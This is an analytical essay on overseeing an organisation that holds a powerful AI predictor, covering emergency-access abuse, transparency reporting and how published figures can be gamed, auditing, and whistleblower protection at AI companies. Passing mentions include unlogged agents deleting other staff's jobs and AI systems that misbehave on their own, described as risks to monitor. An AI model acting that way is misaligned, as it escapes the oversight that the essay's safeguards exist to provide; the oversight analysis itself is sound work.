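Doctors can't predict whose records they will need, so hospital software lets them override its restrictions. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy. But staff also use overrides for routine work. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a Norwegian hospital's access logs and found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The logs were so large, and the recorded reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically check them for misuse.

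Some Norwegian hospitals have two kinds of override, one for emergencies and a general one for legitimate needs that no one foresaw when writing the access rules. Hystad cites Røstad's figures showing that staff at eight hospitals used the general override 54,096 times in one month and the emergency one 67 times. In his own data, from another hospital group in August and September 2013, 180 of 33,577 overrides were emergencies. The most common reason, given in 30 percent of cases, was internal checks and quality control. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each, and senior doctors fewer than eight.

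Separating the two kinds of override made the emergencies easy to review. At five minutes each, one person could review a month's 90 emergency overrides in a working day. Reviewing the other 16,700 or so at the same rate would take nearly nine people working full-time. Under Norway's security code for the health sector, hospitals should follow up every emergency override, but Hystad found that nobody systematically followed up the long logs of the other overrides.

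Software can help review long logs, though nobody knows how much it misses. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, a program analysed 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 of those to managers. In surveys, 14 to 18 percent of staff admitted reading confidential records without a professional reason. The surveys may cover a longer period than the pilot, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the program missed a lot.

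An on-screen warning deters some people. The law required a hospital in Porto to restrict genetic reports to a small group of specialists, so from May 2009 the hospital made everyone else read a warning and give a reason before opening one. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, counts 5,608 attempts by people outside the group up to December 2012. In 45 percent of them the person gave up at the warning, although some may have closed the window and tried again. The other 3,071 attempts went ahead, while the specialists opened reports only 567 times.

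"Urgency" was the most common reason, at 40 percent. About half of those who wrote their own reason said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. They probably should have had access all along, and the legal definition of the group with access was too narrow. Each of the three heaviest users gave nearly the same reason every time, and one claimed urgency in 134 of 137 cases.

Hospital staff also override the locked cabinets that dispense medicines, which skips the pharmacist's check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of studies of these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in cases that were not urgent. The causes included queues and unclear rules.

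### The FBI's exigent letters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a telephone company's analyst moved into the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. Agents first gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas, but later gave "exigent letters" that cited an emergency and promised a subpoena afterwards. Some of those agents moved to a new unit at headquarters and continued the practice there. According to *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010), the unit sent at least 722 such letters between March 2003 and November 2006, asking for records on more than 2,000 telephone numbers.

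Most of the letters stated that the FBI had already sent subpoena requests to prosecutors, but in most cases it hadn't. Many of the letters concerned no emergency. The law did let companies hand over records voluntarily in some emergencies, but many of the letters did not meet the conditions for that either. When the inspector general's staff asked people why they had signed the letters, some said they thought somebody else had reviewed them. Others said they had inherited the practice, that the companies accepted the letters, or that following up was not their job.

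Staff from three telephone companies worked in the unit's office and sometimes typed the letters for agents to sign. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Agents then stopped using even the letters. They asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, by telephone, in person or on sticky notes, and sometimes just looked at a company employee's screen.

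FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and did not stop them. Willie Hulon, who led the counterterrorism division for part of this period, told investigators he had not known about them and had assumed his staff were using the normal legal process, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). In 2006, after the inspector general began asking questions, the FBI started issuing "blanket" letters, eleven in all, to cover past requests, even though the law did not allow retroactive approval. In one case, reporters' telephone records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

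Fine acknowledges that some of the letters helped the FBI assess very serious terrorist threats. He also credits the FBI with ending the practice after his first report in March 2007. It moved the companies' staff out of its offices and deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

The companies' employees were the outsiders best placed to refuse, but they had become part of the team. An embedded evaluator who shares an office with a custodian's staff could become part of the team too, so the emergency alerts should also go to someone who works elsewhere.

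### Emergency surveillance with a court deadline

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act handles emergencies better. The attorney general may approve emergency surveillance before the court does, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. The original deadline was 24 hours, and Congress has lengthened it twice. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it learned about Americans unless the information shows a threat of death or serious injury. In ordinary criminal cases, the deadline for emergency wiretaps is 48 hours.

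Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 of these emergency requests in 2002, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. The court approved 1,228 applications in 2002, so about one in seven had probably begun as an emergency. The increase followed the September 11 attacks and may have been justified. The important point for a custodian is that a judge heard about each case when it began, so unexamined cases couldn't pile up for years, as they did with the FBI's letters.

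Some officials found even this route too slow. From October 2001 President Bush had the NSA intercept some international calls and emails without going to the court. Ashcroft's successor, Alberto Gonzales, later defended this partly by arguing that emergency approval took time, because the attorney general first had to be satisfied that an application would meet the legal standard. Critics replied that the administration could have asked Congress to change the rule. Either way, an emergency route that demands almost as much paperwork as the normal one gives leaders a reason to ignore both.

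### A secret nuclear authority

In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved guidelines that allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without asking him, and detailed instructions followed in late 1959. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, could act if approved procedures had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and he could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

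*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower himself tightened the wording of the conditions so that no commander would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons through accident or misinformation. The instructions ruled out a nuclear response to minor clashes, and the authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or whoever had replaced him. But a commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons against a large conventional attack.

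Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The arrangement did not become public until the early 1980s, and the Defense Department took nearly two more decades to release the details. Because of this secrecy, few people could question the rules. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) recounts that McGeorge Bundy, a White House adviser, warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Robert McMamara, the defense secretary, worried in 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack, yet he recommended renewal the next year, and President Johnson agreed. Research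 by Bruce Blair suggests that some form of the arrangement lasted at least until the late 1980s.

Eisenhower also didn't want commanders to pass the authority down without his approval, according to documents released to the National Security Archive. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied the Pacific command at the time, later wrote that its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had done so. Felt's headquarters lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day, so a condition meant for a catastrophe was routinely met. Ships and bases under him often lost contact with his headquarters too.

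No commander is known to have used the authority. But a custodian that defines an emergency only as "an approver can't be reached" would meet that definition nearly every night.

### How an emergency route decays

People start using an emergency route for ordinary work because it saves time. Suppose the normal approval for a sensitive question takes half an hour and an emergency declaration takes two minutes. A researcher declares an emergency for a question that any approver would have allowed, and the reviewers let it pass because the question was harmless. Colleagues notice and do the same. After a year the reviewers have hundreds of declarations to read, so they skim them.

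Frequent emergency declarations, even harmless ones, make it easier for an insider who wants to misuse the system to hide. Reviewers can read every declaration if there are 12 a year, but if there are 1,200 they can read only a sample, which will probably miss a single improper one.

Making the normal route faster therefore protects the emergency route from overuse. Røstad and Edsberg treated the informative reasons in the hospital's log as needs that the normal rules ought to cover. The hospital in Porto could have asked lawmakers to let doctors read the results of tests they had ordered. If a custodian's staff keep declaring emergencies on Friday evenings, the custodian probably needs an approver on duty then.

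Three measures can reveal the decay early, provided that the external auditor calculates them from the usage record.

The first is the emergency share, the number of emergency uses divided by the total number of sensitive questions. With 10,000 sensitive questions a year, one emergency a month gives a share of about 0.1 percent. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo in which staff used overrides for about 15 percent of the documents they opened. A rising share may reflect a real crisis, as the surveillance figures for 2002 probably did, but the share should fall when the crisis ends.

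The overturn rate is the proportion of emergency uses that reviewers reject. The FBI's letters had no overturn rate because nobody reviewed them. A high rate means that staff misunderstand the rules or are abusing them. A rate of zero is harder to interpret. If one emergency use in ten were improper and reviewers always noticed, they would find none in 30 reviews only about 4 percent of the time. So 30 approvals in a row suggest either that misuse is rare or that the reviewers aren't checking. The auditor can find out which by planting a few improper cases. She should also count the reviews that missed their deadline, because the overturn rate leaves them out.

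The auditor should also look for people who declare emergencies repeatedly. If ten people share 12 emergencies a year, and each emergency is equally likely to fall to any of them, the chance that at least one of them declares five or more is only about 4 percent. Someone may declare that many for an innocent reason, such as working more nights, so the auditor should compare people who work similar shifts. She should also look for people who give the same reason again and again, as the Porto hospital's heaviest users did.

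### When the declarer benefits

A hospital doctor who overrides a record's restrictions usually gains only a few minutes, but a chief executive with emergency access to the predictor could gain a great deal. He could declare an emergency when a rival is about to publish, a regulator is about to rule or a lender is about to withdraw, and use the predictor to decide what to do.

The lender is the hardest case because he could argue, perhaps correctly, that if the custodian went bankrupt, its creditors might sell the weights to someone dangerous, which would threaten many lives. But a bankruptcy takes weeks, so the ordinary approvers would have time to answer. If someone were stealing the weights, the right response would be to shut the system down, which any one person should be able to do without emergency access.

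Executives should be able to request an emergency use but not declare one. The duty officer needs some protection from dismissal, or the chief executive's request will amount to an order. When the request concerns the custodian's own money, legal position or reputation, the officer should refuse it and send it through the normal approvals.

A leader who controls the budget for the night rota can also create the conditions for an emergency by cutting that budget until the second approver is usually unreachable. The auditor should therefore check how often approvers answered and what happened when they didn't.

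Automatic expiry does little if the person who benefits from an emergency can also renew it. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision. A custodian's emergency access should end unless people whom the executives didn't appoint agree to extend it.

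## What custodians publish about their own use

A transparency report is a regular public account of how staff used the system and what went wrong. It reaches the patients, rival laboratories and voters whom the system affects, who never see the files of an auditor reporting to the custodian's board. Anyone can compare one year's figures with the last, or one custodian's with another's, and can hold the custodian responsible if a figure later turns out to be false. But people without access to the system can't check the figures when they are published.

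### A false answer in public

On 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." The answer was false, because the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk.

Wyden had sent Clapper the question the day before the hearing. Clapper's staff privately admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon afterwards, but Clapper did not correct it in public because the programme was secret. Twelve weeks after the hearing, the press published a leaked court order that exposed the programme. Clapper told an interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later wrote to the committee's chair that the answer was "clearly erroneous" and that he had been thinking of a different programme. Prosecutors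 never charged him, and he kept his post until January 2017.

The false answer lasted because the people who knew it was false were not free to say so. A custodian could falsely announce that its staff use the predictor only for medicine, and a closed committee that had seen the usage record would have to stay silent. So at least one person who has seen the full record needs the right to contradict the custodian in public.

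### The spy agencies' yearly count

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began publishing yearly surveillance statistics in June 2014, under Clapper. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the thirteenth edition, covers 2025. The report is probably the closest existing model for a custodian, because in it secret agencies disclose how often they use a power that outsiders can't observe.

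ODNI estimates that Section 702, the programme that collects foreigners' messages, had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, up 20 percent from 2024. It reports that the FBI used 7,413 search terms about Americans, up from 5,518. The new edition gives the purpose of some of the FBI's searches for the first time. In 3,934 cases the American was a target or subject of an FBI investigation, and in 786 the main aim was to protect the person, for example a possible victim of hackers.

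These numbers depend heavily on definitions. If ten FBI agents search for the same email address, ODNI counts one term. If one agent searches for a person's name, passport number and two email addresses, it counts four. When an agent runs 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches about Americans. The NSA counts the terms its lawyers approve, even those nobody uses, while the CIA counts only terms in use.

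The FBI changed its method in the edition for 2022. It had previously counted every search, including repeats, and it switched to counting each term once. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* for that year gives both counts for three years:

| Twelve months to November | Every search | Each term once | Reduction from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 | 36% |
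| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 | 13% |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 | 42% |

The new counting method removed a different share of searches each year, so a reader could not have converted the old figures with a fixed factor. Searches fell in 2022 by 94 percent under the old method and 96 percent under the new one. Part of the fall was unrelated to better behaviour, because about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned possible victims in one investigation of foreign hackers.

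Comparing counts made by different methods can exaggerate a change. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, whose writers campaign for a warrant rule, gives around 200,000 searches for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023, and notes that the FBI changed its counting method in between. The fall between those two figures is more than 70 percent, but the like-for-like fall is 52 percent. ODNI rightly prints the counts from both methods together, and a custodian that changes a definition should do the same.

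Just Security objects to the recent figures because they leave out FBI agents' searches with the untracked filtering tool. The tool let agents choose from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read those people's messages. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024, but the FBI did not switch it off until early 2025. The department told the FISA court that it lacked the historical data to judge whether those searches were lawful. The published totals for 2024 and 2025, 5,518 and 7,413, are therefore minimums. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, nevertheless reports a 94 percent drop between 2022 and 2025.

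A custodian's published figures can be wrong even when it reports honestly. In 2022 the NSA found errors in its figures for each of the previous five years. It had reported 9,707 search terms for 2018, but the corrected number was 13,892. ODNI published the corrections, which outsiders could not have worked out themselves.

The edition for 2022 left out the number of certifications (the yearly approvals that set out which kinds of intelligence the agencies may collect) because it was classified. ODNI also says that it often can't explain changes in the figures without revealing sensitive information. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages the programme collects, although members of Congress have asked for one for years. A custodian will also be tempted to publish the figures that are easy to count and leave out the one that people most want.

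### Government requests and warrant canaries

Google began publishing the number of government requests for its users' data in 2010, and other companies followed, especially after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. These reports let outsiders compare countries and companies. They are more believable than a custodian's report on its own use of an AI would be, because they mostly describe what governments demanded, which a company has little reason to hide.

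Since 2014, the US government has allowed companies to publish the number of secret national-security demands they receive only in broad bands, which Congress wrote into law in 2015. Under one option, the lowest band is 0–249, so a company that received no demands publishes the same figure as one that received 240. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023.

Some companies tried to get around the secrecy with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret order. If an order arrives, the company drops the statement, and readers can infer what happened without being told. In November 2013 Apple stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the section behind the telephone-records programme. The statement did not appear in its later reports. Apple may have received such an order, or its lawyers may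 have adapted the text to the new rules on bands.

Reddit's canary vanished from the report it published in March 2016, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment. Riseup, an email service for activists, let its canary go out of date in late 2016 and confirmed the following February that it had received two sealed warrants from the FBI. The lapse was a correct warning, but users could not be sure of that until Riseup's statement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, helped run a website that tracked canaries and closed it in 2016. It had seen canaries vanish, come back and go out of date, and could not tell why.

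A warrant canary also works only once. After a company removes the statement in response to a first secret order, readers can't learn whether more have arrived. American courts have not settled whether the government could force a company to keep publishing a statement that has become false. In Australia, it has been a crime since 2015 to disclose even that certain warrants do not exist.

A custodian's canary could reveal that a government had secretly demanded use of the predictor. It would do nothing about misuse by the custodian's own leaders, who control its contents.

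### What the law requires on internal use

Three sets of rules now make AI companies report on how they use their own models.

| Rules | Start date | What a company must report about internal use | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of its risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The public gets the plan, and the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries |
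| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | AI Act duties began on 2 August 2025 | How the company has used the model, including to build other models, and its security measures | The European AI Office |

The code binds only the companies that sign it. Delaney and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not state whether it covers a model used only inside a company.

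These laws would not cover many custodians or most self-dealing. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a nonprofit such as LawZero would not be subject to them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chief executive who made $5 million by trading on the predictor's answers would fall far below that threshold. SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lied in its published plan could face a penalty.

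### The IAPS proposal

Companies have wide discretion over what these reports contain. In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a standard that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Under it, a company would have to argue, with evidence, that its internal use is acceptably safe. It would make separate arguments about AI systems that misbehave on their own and about threats from insiders, each covering means, motive and opportunity.

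For insiders, the categories are means, motive and opportunity. Means covers how much the internal model adds to what a person could do with public tools, and whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. Motive covers background checks, breaches of security rules and how many people the company's own programme has flagged. Opportunity covers how many employees hold each level of access (asking questions, retraining the model or handling its weights), what the company logs, and the results of tests in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service.

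A company would file a new report every three months, and within 14 days if a new system or a serious incident undermined its earlier argument. It would also have to set out the strongest objections to its own conclusions and explain anything it left out, so that readers could tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the company's knowledge.

The standard fits a scientific predictor well in one respect and less well in another. It covers any system that poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, so a custodian that releases nothing would always have to report. But Delaney and colleagues judge a system by how much risk it adds beyond that of public tools. A custodian could hardly argue that its predictor adds little, since the predictor is kept in custody because of the danger it adds.

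The evidence about insiders would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a published description of the defences would help a malicious employee get around them. This is a good reason to hide how the monitoring works or which behaviour triggers an alert, but a weaker reason to hide totals. A thief would learn little from knowing that 40 people can use an unfiltered version, while the public would learn a lot if the number was 12 the year before. Regulators may also lack the staff to assess what they receive, and Delaney and colleagues concede that reporting alone is not enough.

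### What AI companies disclose now

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. According to Delaney and colleagues, the card also describes a 24-hour review before that internal use began, and a trial in which people used an unfiltered "helpful-only" version on virology tasks. These facts are useful, but a reader can't learn from them whether any employee asked the unfiltered version something improper.

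Anthropic's risk reports disclose more. In February 2026 the company wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders would need "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it described an employee whose unlogged agents deleted other people's jobs, and published the small percentages of internal traffic that one of its monitors reads. These disclosures are some evidence of candour, because a company that wanted only to look good would have left them out. But Anthropic chose which incidents to describe and could stop describing them next year.

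### A one-page report for a custodian

A custodian could publish a page like the one below on a fixed date each year. The figures are for an imaginary custodian whose 200 researchers ask 4,000 questions a day.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions asked** | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Medicine and public health | 470,000 | 520,000 |
| Agriculture | 200,000 | 210,000 |
| Materials and energy | 150,000 | 170,000 |
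| Testing the system | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| The custodian's own affairs | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| **Sensitive requests** | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused by approvers | 270 | 150 |
| **Emergency declarations** | 9 | 12 |
| Questions asked under them | 20 | 31 |
| Declarations that reviewers rejected | 1 | 1 |
| **Questions asked by or for executives and directors** | 140 | 310 |
| **Violations found** | 11 | 14 |
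| By the custodian / by the auditor / by both | 9 / 5 / 3 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| Dismissed / lost access / warned / left before a decision | 1 / 3 / 5 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 5 / 3 |
| **Findings withheld for more than a year** | 30 | 41 |
| **Auditor's statement** | Signed | Signed, with one reservation |

An outsider who knows nothing about the system can see that the custodian now uses it twice as much for its own affairs, that its leaders ask it more than twice as many questions, and that approvers refuse half as many requests. None of this proves misuse, but a journalist or legislator would know what to ask about.

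### How a custodian could game each figure

The askers choose the labels used in the breakdown by purpose, so they could file a question about a rival's drug under "medicine". The auditor can test the labels by drawing 400 questions at random and classifying them herself. If 6 percent concern the custodian's own affairs, as this year's figures imply, she should find about 24 such questions. Finding 48 or more would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 samples, so it would suggest that some labels are false.

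Approvers can lower the number of refusals by telling requesters informally which questions to drop, or by approving more requests. They can also raise it by refusing harmless requests just before year's end. The fall in refusals from 270 to 150 could therefore mean that staff asked better questions or that approvers had stopped reading the requests. An auditor can distinguish the two by planting improper requests. If approvers caught 38 of 40 last year and only 25 of 40 this year, they have become careless.

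A custodian could keep its count of emergency declarations low by asking hundreds of questions under one declaration, so the page also lists the number of questions. Outside institutions receive the emergency alerts too and can publish their own count. If they received 19 alerts and the custodian reported 12, someone would have to explain the difference.

Leaders can hide their own use by asking an assistant to type the question. The page therefore counts questions asked "for" executives, and the usage record needs a field naming the person who wanted the answer. False entries in that field are the hardest to detect. The auditor can interview assistants in private and compare the record with the executives' diaries, for example by checking for questions about a bank in the week the chief executive met its lenders.

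The number of violations rewards a custodian for not looking. A method that biologists use to estimate animal populations can help here, provided that the custodian and the auditor search for violations separately. This year the custodian found 11 and the auditor found 6, of which 3 were already on the custodian's list. The auditor therefore caught 3 of the custodian's 11. If she caught the same share of all violations, the total is

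N = (11 × 6) / 3 = 22

The two sides found 14 different violations between them, out of an estimated 22, so about eight probably went unnoticed. If the custodian left half its cases off the list at random, the overlap would also shrink by about half and the estimate would stay near 22, so the gap between the published number and the estimate would widen. The estimate is rough because only three cases overlap, and it is probably too low because both sides tend to find the obvious cases.

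The two searches must be independent of each other. The Justice Department and the FBI's own auditors both review the bureau's searches about Americans, but the department's Office of the Inspector General decided that comparing their results was impractical, partly because each office's assessments can influence the other's.

A custodian's penalties look tougher if it leaves out offenders who resigned before they could be disciplined, as seven of the NSA's twelve known offenders did. The last number on that line is the number of such offenders, and each year's four numbers must add up to the number of violations found.

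A custodian can lower its reported number of withheld findings by deciding that some results are not yet "findings". Outsiders with no access can partly check the number using sealed predictions. If the custodian published 900 hashes more than a year ago and has since revealed the text behind 820, then 80 answers remain secret, and a reported total of 41 withheld findings is wrong or needs an explanation. This check misses answers that the custodian never sealed, which only an auditor with the full record could find.

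Every other line depends on the auditor's signature, so a dishonest custodian would try hardest to corrupt the audit. It could hire a lenient firm, narrow the question she answers, or cut her reservation before publication. If the wording of her statement is agreed in advance and published, readers can see when the question has been narrowed. She might have to certify that she saw every executive's entries, that the log accounted for at least 99 percent of metered machine time, and that nobody removed anything from her statement without her saying so. A missing sentence would then warn readers, as a canary statement does, but someone outside the custodian would control it. She should post the signed page on her own website, where the custodian can't edit it.

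A custodian could still replace an auditor who refuses to sign. Companies listed in the United States have faced this problem with their accountants. When an accountant resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The accountant must then state in a public letter whether it agrees with that description. A custodian could accept the same rule in its contract with the auditor, before either side has anything to hide.

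## Staff who refuse or report misuse

Auditors can report only the misuse they know about, and staff usually learn of it first. A director might ask an engineer to raise a threshold without a second signature, or an assistant might be asked to type in someone else's question. Staff can refuse and can tell an outsider. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, a maintenance worker reported a missile officer who was asleep on duty, and John Walker's former wife reported his spying to the FBI.

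Staff who refuse orders can restrain a leader whom approval rules don't bind. A chief executive can rewrite or ignore a rule, but unless he can do all the work himself, he needs somebody to carry out the order. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of President Bush's secret surveillance programme had no legal basis, and James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to approve its renewal. Two White House officials then went to Attorney General John Ashcroft, who was ill in hospital, and he refused too. Bush renewed the programme without them. Comey, the FBI's director and several others prepared to resign, and within days Bush agreed to changes. He could renew the programme without their approval, but he apparently needed them to stay in their jobs. By contrast, the Air Force could easily replace Major Hering, a trainee who asked how he could know that a launch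 order came from a sane president.

### Where a report can go

| Who hears the report | What they can do | How this can fail at a custodian |
|---|---|---|
| A manager or compliance officer | Stop the misuse within hours | The manager may be involved |
| The board | Dismiss an executive | Executives may find out who spoke |
| A regulator or prosecutor | Demand records, seek penalties | The misuse may break no law |
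| The legislature | Hold hearings, change the law | Members may have to keep the secret |
| The press | Tell everyone | The story may spread something dangerous |

Starting at the top of this list usually makes sense, because a report there spreads least and can bring the fastest response, as does moving down if the recipient is implicated or does nothing. Staff at AI companies have run into trouble at the first two steps. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some OpenAI employees warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed their warnings to avoid delaying releases. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI has denied the connection, but Mowshowitz,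 in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds the claim credible.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he announced it on X and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He could make that argument without revealing secrets. Someone who accuses a director of misusing the predictor needs evidence, and the best evidence is the question put to it and the answer it gave. Few people will believe her if she withholds them, but showing them may break the law or give a stranger the design of a weapon.

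### The intelligence agencies' channel

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a way to report misconduct to Congress when the evidence is secret. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or breach of law, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the whistleblower may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow the head's instructions for doing so securely.

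Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, disagreements about policy don't count as urgent concerns. Despite its name, the act didn't forbid retaliation. A presidential order in 2012 and a law in 2014 forbade retaliation against employees. Congress extended similar protection to contractors in 2018, five years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took his documents to journalists.

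The route barely worked in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days. Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing what it said. Congress received it on 25 September, and the House impeached Trump that December. The Senate acquitted Trump, who dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. The officer had not heard the telephone call at the centre of the complaint but had learned of it from several colleagues, so the complaint depended on their willingness to talk.

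Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate a wasteful data-analysis project after several former colleagues complained about it in 2002. The inspector general's report supported much of the complaint, but the government kept nearly all of the report secret. Drake later gave information to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter. The FBI searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including offences under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop. He might never have gone to a reporter if the official route had produced a public result.

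### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

A custodian can use contracts to keep staff from raising concerns outside the organisation. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox exposed the terms, Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI stopped asking for the promise and released former staff from it.

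The next month Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for protection for people who went public after those routes failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

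### What the law protects

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against employees who assess or manage safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The report can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send its reports to their directors every quarter, except to any director a report accuses. The act probably wouldn't protect an executive's assistant, who doesn't assess or manage safety risks. A researcher who reported her boss for trading on the predictor's answers would have to rely on other laws, because the danger wouldn't reach the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, so they might not help her if the custodian itself was trading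 legally.

A bipartisan bill before the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect more people. It covers employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. According to the summary in Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), protected reports can go to Congress, the Justice Department or the employer. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

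Senator Chuck Grassley's office argued in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' severance and secrecy agreements discourage staff from approaching Congress. In June 2026 Grassley, the Act's main sponsor, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

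### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

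Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dismissed researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang says the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and later could not get the IT department to remove it.

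OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that the breach went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once. It has published no evidence, which is normal in employment disputes, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A custodian must be able to dismiss somebody who reads an executive's email without a good reason, but an executive who wants to get rid of a critic can often find a rule the critic has broken.

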